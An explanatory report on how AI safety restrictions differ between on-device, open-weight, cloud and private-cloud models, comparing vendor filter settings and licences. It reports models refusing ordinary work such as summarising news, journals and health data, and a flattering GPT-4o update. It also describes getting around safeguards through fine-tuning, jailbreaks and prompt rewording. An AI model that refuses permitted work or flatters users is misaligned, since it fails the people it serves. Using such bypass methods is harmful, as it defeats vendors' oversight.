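# Should AI safety restrictions depend on where a model runs and whose data it touches?

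## Where models run, whose data they read and what restricts them

AI safety restrictions are the rules and technical measures that limit what people can get from a general-purpose AI model, such as a chatbot or an image generator. Companies designed many of these restrictions for models on their own servers, where they receive every request and can refuse it. Models now also run on phones and laptops, and people use them on diaries, messages and family photographs. Vendors, privacy lawyers and safety researchers disagree about how far the rules for a company's server should apply to a person's own phone.

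A model is a large file of numbers, called weights or parameters. The developer sets them during training by repeatedly adjusting them using huge amounts of text or images. Using the trained model is called inference. Each time, a computer loads the weights, takes in a request (the prompt) and calculates an output. Training a leading model takes a data centre, but inference needs only a machine with enough memory for the weights. A phone can run a small model.

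### Four places to run a model

An on-device model runs on hardware the user holds. Phone and computer makers now ship such models inside the operating system. Apple's standard model has about 3 billion parameters, compressed to 2 bits each in the 2025 version, which makes the file roughly a gigabyte. *Explore prompt design & safety for on-device foundation models* (2025), an Apple talk for app developers, compares that parameter count with the hundreds of billions in a large server model and advises against relying on the small model for facts, arithmetic or code. Apple (2025) recommends it for tasks such as summarising and rewriting text. Apple's 2026 line-up adds a 20-billion-parameter model for its most capable devices, which activates only 1 to 4 billion parameters at a time. On many Android phones the equivalent is Google's Gemini Nano. The operating system manages it, and Oliveira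 (2026), in *Less Is More*, ruled it out for a word game partly because an app developer cannot swap in another model.

Oliveira instead used open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. The finished game uses two models: a 614-megabyte download for phones with at least 2 gigabytes of memory, and a 2.6-gigabyte download for phones with at least 8. Neither was much good at the job. Oliveira first had the model write whole puzzles, but after five days of failures had it write three short hints per word.

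Phone-sized models are not representative of open-weight models, though. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which is far too big for a phone, is downloaded more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. The paper also cites estimates that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by 6 to 12 months. Users who can afford it can run the large models on a powerful workstation or a rented server, so "open-weight" does not mean "on-device".

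A cloud model runs on the provider's servers, and the user reaches it over a network, through an app, a website or a programming interface. Most people who use ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini use them this way. Encryption protects the request on its way to the server, but the server has to decrypt it before the model can process it. After that, the user depends on the provider's promises and internal controls. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, which introduces a rival product, warns that a new software version may start logging sensitive text without any outsider noticing, or that an administrator may accidentally copy user data while repairing a server.

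Providers also keep logs to catch abuse. Ansari (2026) found in *Beyond Training* that OpenAI's developer platform keeps these logs for 30 days by default, and the standard tier of Google's keeps them for 90 days. OpenAI leaves approved customers' content out of these logs.

### How private cloud inference works

Private cloud inference is an attempt to give users the power of a server model without letting the provider read or keep what they send. The model runs on the provider's machines, but the provider builds them to prevent both. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, is the best-documented consumer example.

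When a task is too heavy for the iPhone's own model, the phone asks a load balancer, a server that distributes work, for a small set of available machines ("nodes"). The phone checks each node's certificate and a cryptographic measurement of its software. Apple publishes the measurements of its approved software in a public log that nobody can alter undetected, and the phone sends data only to a node whose measurement matches an entry. It encrypts the request to the keys of those nodes, so the load balancer and the other machines along the way cannot read it. A relay run by another company hides the phone's IP address, and a single-use credential shows that the request is legitimate without identifying the user.

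The node decrypts the request, runs the model, returns the answer and deletes the data. Apple left out the tools administrators normally use to look inside a server, including remote login and general-purpose logging. The node reports only a fixed set of metrics that Apple reviews in advance. Every reboot also replaces the keys to the node's storage with new random ones, which makes anything left on the disk unreadable.

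Outside researchers can inspect Private Cloud Compute's published software, which gives users more assurance than a privacy policy. But inspection can't show whether an app sent more of the user's data than the task needed. In *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary*, Chung and Badhe (2026) scored the public documentation of Private Cloud Compute and three on-device systems from 0 to 3, and all four scored only 1 on data minimisation. (Both work at Google, and the scores measure documented controls, not leaks.) Apple is also extending Private Cloud Compute to NVIDIA chips in Google's data centres, as described in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*. The stated requirements are the same, but the full set of protections is due to be phased in over the summer of 2026.

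The design makes safety enforcement harder. If the system works as Apple describes, the company cannot look back through a user's requests for signs of abuse. It can still count requests, and it sets a daily limit for each iCloud account (Apple, 2026).

### Six layers of restriction

Developers stack restrictions because each one sometimes fails. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this defence-in-depth. In the 2025 talk, Apple's safety engineer compared the stack to slices of Swiss cheese, where harm gets through only if the holes line up. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) reported that sophisticated attackers still got past safeguards about half the time when they had 10 attempts. The layers below are listed in the order they apply, from before a model exists to after its release.

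Developers can first restrict a model by leaving dangerous material out of its training data. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, by Casper and colleagues, reviews research suggesting that this works best for whole technical fields. For example, filtering out text related to biological risks significantly reduced what models knew about the subject. Filtering for toxicity or narrow scientific topics gave less durable results, and one attempt on gpt-oss did not work. Casper and colleagues also reviewed developers' own documentation and found little reporting on most technical safeguards, so it is often hard to know what a given developer did.

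Trained refusal comes from a later stage, in which the developer trains the model on examples and ratings of good behaviour, including when to decline. OpenAI describes the behaviour it is aiming for in its Model Spec, and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains the reasoning behind it. The refusals are stored in the weights, so anyone who has the weights can remove the refusals by training the model a little further, which is called fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues report thousands of open-weight text models whose makers did this. A person without the weights has to find a jailbreak, a prompt that gets round the refusal.

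Input and output filters are programs separate from the main model, and are often small models themselves. An input filter checks the prompt before the main model processes it, and an output filter checks the answer before the user gets it. Apple's on-device filters check both prompts and answers, and they treat the app developer's instructions as input too. With an open-weight model on a private computer, removing a filter can be as simple as not running it. People use the word "guardrail" for both filters and trained refusal. A false refusal occurs when either one blocks a harmless request.

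A usage policy is a contract that lists what a user or developer may not do with the model. It doesn't prevent breaches by itself, so its effectiveness depends on whether the provider can detect them and respond.

A cloud provider can monitor accounts by tying requests to an account and looking for patterns, and it can limit how fast the account sends requests or shut it down. Ansari judged that working commercial technology already exists for 15 of 20 controls of this general kind, but the ratings cover large cloud providers, and Ansari treats models on people's own hardware as a gap in coverage. A vendor could bring monitoring to the device through client-side scanning, in which software checks content on the user's own machine and reports matches to someone else. A filter that blocks a request without reporting it is not client-side scanning, although the two can use similar technology.

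Where a model runs also affects whether its developer can update or withdraw it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then went back to the old version after outside evaluation found the new one excessively flattering and apt to encourage self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, whose copies OpenAI cannot retrieve. A vendor's on-device model falls in between, because the vendor can still change it through system updates. Apple's *What's new in the Foundation Models framework* (2026) describes one such change, made to the guardrails in iOS 26.4 to reduce false refusals. Changes can also have the opposite effect. In the forum thread *Has something in FoundationModels guardrails changed recently?* a developer complained that requests which had worked for weeks began to fail around the release of iOS 26.5.

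The table shows which layers exist in each arrangement and who can remove them.

| Layer | Vendor's on-device model | Open-weight model the user installs | Ordinary cloud model | Private cloud inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data choices | Yes; only the vendor can redo the training | Sometimes; a user can add the missing material by fine-tuning | Yes; only the provider can redo the training | Yes; only the provider can redo the training |
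| Trained refusal | Yes; under the vendor's control | Often; any user with some skill can remove it | Yes; under the provider's control | Yes; under the provider's control |
| Input and output filters | Yes; the vendor can remove them, and app developers can relax them where the vendor offers a setting | Optional; any user can switch them off | Yes; under the provider's control | Possible on the server; under the provider's control |
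| Usage policy | Yes, but the vendor seldom sees a breach | Licence terms at most, with little means of enforcement | Yes; the provider can enforce it through accounts | Yes, but the provider cannot see the content |
| Account monitoring and bans | No monitoring of content by default | None | Yes; the provider can waive part of it | Limits on the number of requests; no monitoring of content |
| Updates and withdrawal | Through system updates, which a user can put off | New versions only; old copies keep working | At once | At once |

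The table shows a sharper difference between open-weight models and everything else than between device and cloud. A vendor's on-device model keeps most of the layers that a cloud model has. It mainly lacks monitoring, as does private cloud inference. With open weights, the developer cannot recall the model, and users can get round its built-in safeguards. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on how governments might handle such models, starts from these two problems. The protection on a vendor's on-device model also has gaps. Apple has offered developers a toolkit for training small add-ons to its on-device model, and jailbreaks do not depend on where a model runs.

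### Location, data and task

Talk of "private AI" tends to merge three questions that have separate answers.

An app can change where its model runs in the middle of a conversation. In one of Apple's 2026 demonstrations, a crafts app analyses the user's photos with the on-device model, then sends the whole conversation to Private Cloud Compute to suggest projects. Apple's software also lets developers add cloud models from Anthropic and Google.

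Chung and Badhe point out that local inference determines only where the computing happens, not whose data the model reads. Their example is a meeting assistant that never leaves the laptop but still combines calendar entries, emails, drafts and facts it has inferred from them. Much of that material comes from colleagues or is about them. A person's "own" data, if that means whatever is on their device, therefore includes a lot of information about other people.

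Some vendors set different rules for content transformation and open-ended generation. In content transformation, the model reworks something the user supplies, as when it summarises a report or translates a letter. In open-ended generation, it supplies content or knowledge that was not in the input. According to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, OpenAI's February 2025 document barred the model from generating or transforming sexual content involving minors. The model could transform hazardous information and sensitive personal data that the user provided, but was not to produce them afresh. Apple has a looser guardrail setting for some transformation tasks, which a reply in the forum thread *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?* recommends for summarising news articles.

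The difference between transformation and generation matters because of marginal risk, the harm a model adds beyond what people could already do with other available tools. A summary of a dangerous document gives its owner little that the document did not. But some requests combine the two. "Tidy up these notes and fill in the missing steps" involves both, and software may have trouble distinguishing it from "tidy up these notes", which is only transformation.

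### Four cases

Four hypothetical cases give these distinctions something to work on.

- **Case (a).** A woman keeps a private journal, and several entries describe a violent crime in detail and name the people involved. She asks the model that came with her phone to summarise them. The text stays on the phone, and the task is transformation.
- **Case (b).** She pastes the same entries into an ordinary cloud chatbot and asks for the same summary. Only the location has changed.
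- **Case (c).** A student loads a photo of a classmate into an open-weight image generator on a laptop and asks for a new picture of that person. It could be a cartoon for a birthday card or a humiliating fake. The classmate does not know about it, and no company receives the photo or the result.
- **Case (d).** Someone asks an open-weight model on a home computer for help with breaking into a company's network. The prompt contains nobody's personal data, and the user wants knowledge and working code that the prompt does not supply.

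## What Apple, Google, Microsoft and others allow on devices and in the cloud

Microsoft and Google give cloud customers more freedom to loosen safety filters than they give developers who use their on-device models. This suggests that neither company thinks a model needs fewer restrictions because it runs on someone's own phone. Apple's on-device products do have looser settings than its cloud products, but only in one respect. In most cases the app developer chooses the settings, and the person using the app has to accept them.

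### Apple

Apple's *SystemLanguageModel*, the reference page for its on-device model, describes the company's filters, called guardrails, as controls that flag sensitive content in the model's input and output. A developer picks one of two guardrail modes in the app's code when setting up the model.

*Safety and Best Practices*, a chapter of an independent guide for app developers, describes how the filters work in the default mode. They check instructions, prompts, answers and tool calls, which are the model's requests to other software, such as a database search. If a filter finds a problem, the app gets an error instead of an answer, and the developer decides what to show the user. The model may still decline a request that passes the filters.

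The other mode, "permissive content transformations", is for apps that summarise or reword text the user supplies. Requests no longer produce an error just because the text is sensitive. An Apple employee in the forum thread *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?* told developers they could use this mode to "turn the guardrails off", while *Safety and Best Practices* says it does not disable safety. Both can be right if "guardrails" means only the filters, because the model is still trained to refuse some requests. The Apple employee also warned that the model may still refuse in this mode.

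In the default mode, a blocked request produces a standard error that software can recognise, but in the permissive mode a refusal is ordinary text, such as "I cannot help with that". In the thread *Model w/ Guardrails Disabled Still Frequently Refuses to Summarize Text*, an Apple engineer explained that an app cannot always distinguish such a refusal from a real answer. Asking the model why it refused doesn't solve the problem, because the model may invent a reason.

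The permissive mode covers only plain text. Many apps ask for structured output, where the model fills in fields the developer has defined, such as a name, a date and a category. The default checks still apply to those requests, even if the developer chose the permissive mode. A developer building a snooker app cites Apple's documentation for this limit in *False-positive guardrail blocks guided generation for sports data*, and *Safety and Best Practices* reports a test that confirmed it.

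Apple may draw the line there because a model can decline in words when it answers in plain text but not when it fills in a date field, and the app may act on whatever ends up in that field. This can't be the whole explanation, because the Apple engineer also said that an app can catch a refusal as a separate error only with structured output.

The limit matters in case (a), where a woman wants her phone to summarise journal entries about a violent crime. The app's developer can use the permissive mode if the app asks for a paragraph. But the default filters apply if it asks for a list of dates, people and moods to put in a calendar, even though the phone, the journal and its owner are the same.

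The permissive mode also relies on the developer to describe the task accurately. The snooker developer used it for the request "Tell me about Judd Trump" (a professional player), which the default filters had blocked. The app looked Trump up on the developer's server and wrote an answer. That is closer to answering a question than to rewording a user's text, yet the permissive mode allowed it. This suggests that the software doesn't check whether a task is really a transformation, though one example can't show what else the mode would allow.

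Apple uses a contract to cover some of what its software does not check. Developers who use the framework agree to follow its acceptable use requirements, a separate set of rules about permitted purposes. They also agree to "maintain reasonable guardrails" in support of those rules, according to the text reproduced in Law Insider's *Foundation Models Framework Clause Samples*. The clause does not define "reasonable". It makes no exception for the permissive mode, so a developer who relaxes Apple's filters may have to add other checks.

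The same requirements govern adapters, the small add-ons that developers can train for the on-device model. Apple's agreement for enterprise developers defines an adapter as an add-on that fine-tunes the model for a purpose the requirements permit (Apple, 2025). Developers must also keep adapters compatible with the current model. Apple has shipped three versions since iOS 26.0, so developers can't keep using an old model and its behaviour indefinitely.

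A contract like this works only if developers know about it. The developer who started the thread about refused summaries was building a news app and had filed about a dozen reports on the framework. After an Apple engineer mentioned the acceptable use rules, the developer replied that the rules were new to them.

People who use the apps are subject to a different document, the Apple Intelligence Usage Terms. The terms cover Siri AI and everything that runs on Apple's models, without distinguishing between device and cloud. Apple reserves the right to restrict or suspend access for "excessive, abusive, automated, fraudulent, illegal or otherwise unreasonable use". The listed factors for judging unreasonable use are the volume, frequency and complexity of requests, the demand on the system and patterns of use. Apple could assess most of these without reading a prompt.

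Apple counts how often an app calls the on-device model but does not log its inputs or outputs, according to a reply in the forum thread *Apple's PCC + Foundation Models*, written when the framework offered only that model. The rule against illegal use applies on the phone, but without those logs Apple has no routine way to notice a breach there.

### Apple's private cloud has fewer settings

Since iOS 27, developers have been able to send requests to a larger model on Private Cloud Compute. Apple's *Adding server-side intelligence with Private Cloud Compute* shows that switching from the on-device model requires changing one line of code. The server model can handle 32,000 tokens (pieces of words) at a time, compared with 4,000 for the on-device model.

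The permissive mode doesn't carry over to the server model. Two developers on Apple's *Foundation Models* forum reported in September and October 2026 that the server model has no guardrail setting, and Apple's code examples for it don't include one. The server model does have input and output filters. One of the developers worked out which filter had blocked each request by sending the same text again with the instruction to reply only "OK". If the model replied, the input had passed and the output filter must have blocked the original answer. If the request was blocked again, the input filter was responsible.

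These tests add evidence missing from the earlier comparison of restrictions, which listed filters on private cloud inference only as a possibility. A filter can run on the same sealed server as the model, so Apple can block a response without anyone at the company reading it.

Developers therefore have to choose between a less restricted model and a more capable one. The developer who ran the tests wanted to extract facts about shipwrecks from web pages. In permissive mode, the on-device model never refused, but it made up facts. The server model was more capable, but its filters blocked many of the pages about warships.

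Developers have to apply to use Apple's server model, and their apps must have fewer than 2 million downloads. heise online's *Apple releases large cloud model for free to smaller developers* describes the download limit as a condition for free use, which suggests that the limit is about cost. Users can pay to raise their daily limit on requests, but paying doesn't loosen the filters.

Developers can also avoid Apple's models. According to Apple's *Foundation Models* documentation, the framework accepts open-source models that run on the device. The guardrail setting applies to Apple's own on-device model, so two journal apps on one phone can have different restrictions even if neither sends anything over the network.

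### Microsoft

Microsoft's small language model for Windows, Phi Silica, runs on the user's PC. Its filters sort content into four categories: hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. A passage can fall into more than one. The violence category covers descriptions of weapons as well as physical attacks, so the filters could easily flag the journal in case (a).

Each category has a severity scale, and a developer sets the highest severity that the filter will let through. Prompts and responses have separate settings. Microsoft gives these levels for Windows:

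- **Low** returns only content with a severity score of 0 or 1.
- **Medium**, the default, returns content with a score from 0 to 3.
- **High** is "not available", and Microsoft says it currently blocks content that scores 3 or more.

The last two descriptions overlap, since a score of 3 is in both the range the filter returns and the range it blocks. The code sample on the same page is more puzzling, because it sets the limit for sexual content in prompts to High, the level the text rules out. It also uses a level called Minimum, which the text never explains.

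The text and the sample could both be right if developers can let in more severe material than the model may return. Microsoft's explanation of the unavailable level concerns content that the model returns, while the sample uses High only for a prompt and never sets a response above Medium. This arrangement would suit an app that summarises a user's own distressing text. But Microsoft defines the levels only once and does not distinguish between prompts and responses, so the sample may be wrong. It is safer to assume that Medium is the loosest dependable setting.

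Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, sorts text into the same four categories but names its four severity levels safe, low, medium and high. By default it blocks medium and high. According to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, every customer can make the filters stricter or loosen them to block only high-severity content. Only approved customers can turn the filters off or have them label content without blocking it. Approval is open only to "managed customers", and Microsoft was not accepting new ones when it wrote the page.

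The level names are easy to misread because "medium" is the most severe content that gets through on Windows but the least severe content that the default filter stops on Azure. Microsoft says it designed the Windows filters to be similar to Azure's. If each of Azure's four levels covers two points on the Windows scale, both defaults let through the same content, safe and low-severity. Any Azure customer can also let medium-severity content through, and a few can remove the filters. A Windows developer can do neither, at least according to the text.

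Microsoft is stricter on the device, where it can't see what people do, than in its cloud. It may want more control where it has less oversight, or the difference may just reflect that the on-device product is newer and has fewer options.

Azure customers can switch filter settings from one text request to the next. A company could use a loose setting when its app summarises a customer's document and a stricter one when the app answers open questions. Microsoft doesn't require customers to vary filters by task. However, they must keep certain filters on to stay covered by Microsoft's Customer Copyright Commitment, a promise to defend them against some copyright claims.

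Microsoft advises Phi Silica developers to take more precautions than the software enforces. In its transparency note for the model, it tells them to always enable content moderation in user-facing apps and to include a "kill switch" that can quickly disable the model if a safety problem appears. It calls abuse monitoring essential now that the model also runs on ordinary PCs without a special AI chip. But Microsoft receives none of the prompts and tells developers not to log them without informed consent, so developers are left to monitor mostly user reports and statistics such as how often the filters block something.

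In the note, Microsoft also warns against designing apps that feed the model health records or financial details without appropriate safeguards, even though it counts local processing as a privacy benefit.

### Google

Websites and extensions can use Gemini Nano, Google's on-device model, through desktop Chrome, which downloads the model the first time a site uses it. *The Prompt API* (2025), Google's instructions for developers, tells them to acknowledge the company's Generative AI Prohibited Uses Policy before they start. Developers can specify the languages and format of the output, and extensions can also adjust how varied the answers are. The instructions do not describe a setting for how much violent or sexual content to allow.

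The same policy covers the cloud version of Gemini. Google adds built-in filters for problems such as toxic language and hate speech, and developers can adjust some of them. Businesses that build customer-service agents on Google Cloud can also choose ready-made levels of safety guardrails, including "Balanced" and "Strict", or use a custom option to adjust or disable individual guardrails.

Google forbids the same uses on devices and in the cloud, but offers more settings in the cloud. The main prohibitions cover child sexual abuse, violent extremism, self-harm and intimate images made or shared without consent, according to Google's *A roadmap for safer generative AI for young people*. Google adds restrictions for minors wherever the model runs, such as a ban on content that promotes disordered eating.

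On Android, a developer who wants a model that behaves differently from Gemini Nano has to ship one with the app, as Oliveira did for the word game.

### Other cloud services and open-weight models

Several companies that sell AI services to businesses let customers decide how strict the filters are. Mistral AI's *Moderation & Guardrailing* explains how customers can send a threshold for each category, such as sexual content or self-harm, with a request. IBM's *Filtering foundation model content with AI guardrails* describes filters that are on by default but that customers can disable by changing a threshold. In Oracle's *Add AI Guardrails to OCI Generative AI Dedicated AI Cluster Endpoints* (2026), customers with dedicated hardware can add filters and choose whether these block a request or only report the problem alongside the answer.

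OpenAI and Anthropic rely more on usage policies, training models to refuse, and monitoring. OpenAI's exemption from abuse logging depends on who the customer is. The Model Spec's looser rule for transforming a user's own material depends on the task, not on where the model runs.

Anthropic has also varied its rules by customer. Its usage policy sets extra requirements, including review by a qualified person, for high-risk uses such as legal and financial advice. In 2025 Anthropic clarified that these requirements apply to output that goes to consumers but not to business-to-business uses. It has said it may tailor restrictions in contracts with certain government customers.

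Some open-weight models have licences that ban specific uses, while others have licences with almost no conditions. Meta's licence for its Llama models requires users to follow an acceptable use policy that forbids activities such as creating malicious code. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b under the Apache 2.0 licence, and DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence. Both are standard open-source licences that contain no list of forbidden uses.

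In case (d), the attempt to break into a company's network, using a Llama model to write the attack code would breach Meta's licence. Using DeepSeek's R1 would not breach its MIT licence, although the break-in would still be a crime. The difference has little practical effect on a home computer, because neither Meta nor DeepSeek receives the request.

### How the rules compare

The table covers the settings and policies that vendors describe to customers. "Device" means the vendor's own on-device product where it has one.

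| Vendor | Device rule | Cloud rule | Who can change it | What triggers a looser setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | Filters on by default; permissive mode for plain text | Filters on; no setting for developers | App developer, on the device only | The developer declares a transformation task |
| Microsoft | Filters on at Medium; High listed as unavailable | Same default, if the scales match; any customer can allow medium severity | App developer or cloud customer; Microsoft must approve switching filters off | The cloud customer's choice, or approval as a managed customer |
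| Google | Chrome developers must acknowledge the usage policy; no documented filter setting | Same policy; adjustable filters | Cloud customer | The cloud customer's choice |
| Mistral, IBM and Oracle | Not covered by these cloud settings | Customer sets thresholds or chooses how filters respond | Cloud customer | The cloud customer's choice |
| OpenAI | gpt-oss has an open-source licence with no list of forbidden uses | Usage policy, trained refusal and abuse logs | OpenAI | Transforming the user's material; approval for the logging exemption |
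| Anthropic | No on-device product | Usage policy, trained refusal and monitoring | Anthropic | Business-only use for some requirements; some government contracts |
| Other open-weight models | Licence terms, sometimes with banned uses | The hosting company's terms also apply | Anyone who has the weights | Nothing; the user can remove the safeguards |

### Do the differences follow location, task or customer?

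Where a model runs doesn't reliably predict how strict its filters are. Apple offers its looser mode only on the device, while Microsoft and Google offer theirs only in the cloud. Even Apple's mode is a weak example of a location rule, because Apple defines it by task and promises not to read requests whether they are processed on the device or on Private Cloud Compute. If privacy alone justified the looser mode, Apple could offer it on Private Cloud Compute too.

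Where a model runs affects enforcement much more than it affects the rules. Apple applies the same usage terms on devices and in the cloud, and Google applies the same list of forbidden uses to both, but neither company routinely sees what people ask an on-device model. A woman who asks a model on her phone to summarise her journal may get the same refusal she would get from a cloud chatbot, but the text is much less likely to end up in an abuse log.

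Two of the clearest exceptions, Apple's permissive mode and OpenAI's rule on transforming user-supplied material, depend on the type of task. The task matters little elsewhere. Microsoft's and Mistral's filters score content by category and severity, so a summary of a violent diary entry can get the same score as a newly written violent story. Azure customers can set different thresholds for summarizing and for writing new text, but they have to build that distinction themselves.

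The type of customer fits the most cases. Microsoft lets only approved customers switch off Azure's filters. OpenAI leaves approved customers' content out of its abuse logs, and Anthropic has different requirements for products that serve consumers and those that serve businesses. IBM, Oracle and Google Cloud give their business customers wide control. A business has usually signed a contract and given the vendor its name, so the vendor has someone to hold responsible. Phone owners have often done the same through an Apple or Google account, but they get no comparable choice.

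This pattern also has exceptions. Every Azure customer can allow medium-severity content without approval, and any app developer can select Apple's permissive mode. Some of the pattern may reflect engineering more than principle. Cloud platforms have had longer to build detailed controls, and their business customers ask for them. Chrome's lack of a filter setting doesn't necessarily mean Google has decided that local users should never have one.

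None of these settings depends on whose data the model reads. Apple's permissive mode covers text that the user supplies, which could be a private diary or messages from an ex-partner. Azure has a filter, off by default, that detects names, addresses and other identifying details in the model's output, but it doesn't distinguish the user's details from anyone else's.

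## The case for looser rules on a person's own device and data

Some app developers think a model on someone's own phone should work on whatever that person gives it. One developer, who posted in the thread *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?*, described a situation almost identical to case (a). The developer was testing an app on a personal journal when Apple's filter rejected a passage about a violent crime against a friend. The developer agreed that safety matters but called the block censorship, "however well intentioned", and argued that people need to discuss unsafe things, partly for their own safety.

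Complaints like this can draw on four arguments. They have different premises, so someone can accept one and reject the rest.

### Ownership

The ownership argument starts from the premise that people may use their own tools on their own material unless they harm someone else. The phone and the journal both belong to the user, so anyone who wants to restrict the use has to point to such a harm, not just to discomfort with the subject.

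The second premise is weaker than it looks, because the user owns the phone but has little control over the model that comes with it. Bogadi (2026), in *Intent to Ship*, proposed letting every website use the model built into Google's Chrome browser. In the discussion that followed, the Chrome engineer Reilly Grant put the arrangement in five words: "The browser picks the model." (Grant's reason was that one shared model saves users from downloading a large file for every site.)

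The user may not be the one who decides to run a model on their own device. According to TrendAI's *The Browser Is Now an AI Runtime*, Chrome installs a 4.27-gigabyte model on suitable desktop computers without asking, and any secure website can then run it without a consent prompt. TrendAI sells security products, so it has a reason to stress the risk. According to MDN's *Prompt API*, a reference page for web developers, the user must also have interacted with the page recently, but someone who clicks on a page hasn't necessarily agreed to run a language model.

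Owning a device also gives people a strong claim to install a different model on it, but a weaker claim to make the manufacturer loosen the built-in one. Apple is entitled to sell a phone whose built-in model declines certain subjects, just as a publisher is entitled to sell a dictionary without swear words.

### No audience

A social network removes a graphic post because other people would see it. But if a user's text and its summary stay on the phone, nobody else can learn what the user wrote or be upset or misled by the summary.

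Some apps depend on this privacy. MacStories' *Foundation Models, Apps, and Shortcuts* describes Activas, an app in which people discuss their health data with Apple's model entirely offline. With an ordinary cloud model, they would have to send that data to a company.

The argument assumes that the output stays private, but the user can paste it into a message in seconds. It also assumes that output does harm only if other people see it, which is false for a lot of dangerous material. Attack code, for example, does damage when someone runs it, even if nobody else reads it.

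A model's output can also harm the user, even if no one else sees it. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that was excessively flattering, and a model that agrees with someone's worst ideas is no safer in a private conversation.

### The vendor's part in each use

A cloud provider runs the model for every request, while the vendor of an on-device model supplies it once and the user's own hardware runs it. On this view, an on-device model is like a word processor, whose maker does not approve each letter people write with it and would not expect blame for a threatening one.

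The vendor also can't investigate most misuse on a person's own device. Google's help page *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* says the company uses automated systems and human reviewers to look for misuse of its AI products. The reviewers cannot examine a prompt that never leaves someone's laptop.

But a model contributes much more to the result than a word processor does. The vendor chose the training data, trained the model to refuse some requests, and still releases updates that change which requests succeed. The vendor is therefore partly responsible for what the model can supply from its training, but much less so for text that the user wrote and asked the model to shorten.

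### When the user already has the text

A refusal protects someone only if the output would have given the user something new. The woman in case (a) already has her journal and remembers what happened. If the phone refuses to summarise it, the main effect is that she has to write the summary herself, so letting the model do it adds almost no risk.

There are exceptions, since a summary could turn the scattered instructions in a long technical manual into a usable plan, and a translation could let someone read a dangerous document they already had. This is rarely a problem with news articles or diaries.

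I think this is the strongest of the four arguments, but it has little to do with phones.

The woman in case (b), who pastes the same entries into a cloud chatbot, already has the text too, so justifying special treatment for on-device models also requires one of the other arguments.

### What Apple's developers reported

Apple opened its on-device model to app developers in 2025, and complaints about false refusals began that summer, during the iOS 26 betas. The developer who started the thread *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?* was building a news reader. The filters rejected many mainstream political articles, and apparently any article about someone dying. Another developer, working on an offline camping assistant, reported that the filters blocked more than half of all prompts, including questions about purifying water and where to pitch a tent.

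In the third beta, the model wouldn't name the capital of France. The developer who noticed this found that it also wouldn't name the capitals of several other real countries, but it answered for the fictional Gondor and Westeros. The developer guessed that the names of real countries were triggering a filter for political topics. By the fourth beta, the model was answering the questions about real countries again.

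An Apple employee apologised in the thread and said the company was working to reduce false positives. The employee asked for examples of blocked prompts, along with the user's language and region, because these settings affect the filters. The news and journal developers could try the permissive mode, at least for plain text. Another developer avoided the problem in an email app by asking the model to summarise "the text" instead of "the content".

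More complaints followed the iOS 26.4 update in 2026. In *26.4 Foundation Model rejects most topics*, the developer of a published research app wrote that the model now rejected almost every topic, even "MIT Innovation". Apple asked for the prompts and suggested giving the model a clear role, such as a newsroom expert who helps people understand web articles. The thread doesn't record a fix.

A developer on Apple's forum reported that the second beta of iOS 27 broke an app that wrote short summaries of users' own glucose readings and menstrual cycles, without giving medical advice. The app had worked since early 2026, but after the update the model refused every prompt. The permissive mode didn't help, because the model itself refused even after the text passed the filter. A second developer described similar trouble with a journaling app, which still worked on iOS 26. Apple didn't answer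 either developer in the thread.

That beta period had wider problems, though. In *Foundation Models are broken in iOS 27 Beta*, a developer testing the fourth beta found that the model searched for tools that didn't exist and printed its reasoning before its answers. It also sometimes replied that it could not "generate text", its basic function. Some of the refusals in the betas may therefore have been bugs rather than decisions about health or violence.

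These failures can push people towards models with fewer safeguards. The journal developer considered switching to a downloaded model whenever Apple's filter blocked a request, and a developer in the 26.4 thread had already switched to a custom model for the affected features. If many developers do this, the main effect of Apple's filters will be that a different model summarises the diary, and that model may have no filters.

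### How common are false refusals?

We can't tell from the forum posts how common refusals are, because people post when something fails and nobody knows how many similar requests succeeded. The most specific figures come from *Plenty of LanguageModelSession.GenerationError.refusal errors after 26.4 update*, a post by a developer whose app turns transcribed speech into structured data. The developer reported that refusals rose from almost none to roughly 30% of requests after the update, and that about 80% of the refused requests succeeded when retried with a slightly different randomness setting. If those figures are right, one retry would cut the failure rate to about 6%. But they describe one app, and the developer didn't publish the prompts.

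Apple has described its iOS 26.4 changes as a way to reduce false refusals, which could be true despite these complaints. Apple was describing its guardrails, while the developers were mostly getting refusals from the model itself, such as "I apologize, but I cannot fulfill this request." The same update could have loosened the filters and made the model more cautious, in which case looser filter settings alone would not fix the refusals.

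In the most careful test on Apple's forum, the developer who wanted facts about shipwrecks asked Apple's server model about wartime wrecks and, for comparison, a ship lost in a cyclone. The model answered correctly about the cyclone wreck but refused many requests about the wartime ones, and none of 14 retries succeeded. Because the task was the same, this suggests that the filters were reacting to the subject of war.

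Another developer got less consistent results when requesting explanations of songs. The server model refused to explain "Question" by the Moody Blues, then accepted an identical request 52 seconds later. The on-device model in permissive mode handled the prompts that the server model refused.

A proper test would run the same harmless requests, including some that involve diaries and health records, through each version of a model, and count the filter's blocks separately from the model's refusals. It would also need harmful requests, because a model that never refuses anything has a false-refusal rate of zero.

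### Mozilla's objection to Google's policy

A website can use a browser to play video or draw pictures without agreeing to a list of forbidden subjects. But Google's 2025 instructions for Chrome's Prompt API, which lets websites use the model on a visitor's computer, told developers to acknowledge such a list, the prohibited uses policy.

Jake Archibald of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, objected that some of these restrictions go further than the law. CyberInsider reports that Archibald's examples included bans on certain categories of content and on "misleading" information. Archibald also argued that it was unclear whether the visitor, the website's operator or the model's provider would be responsible when a visitor's own text broke the policy. This could happen on a website that summarises visitors' diaries.

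Google's *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* mentions exceptions for certain educational, artistic, journalistic and academic uses, but not for private use of a person's own writing.

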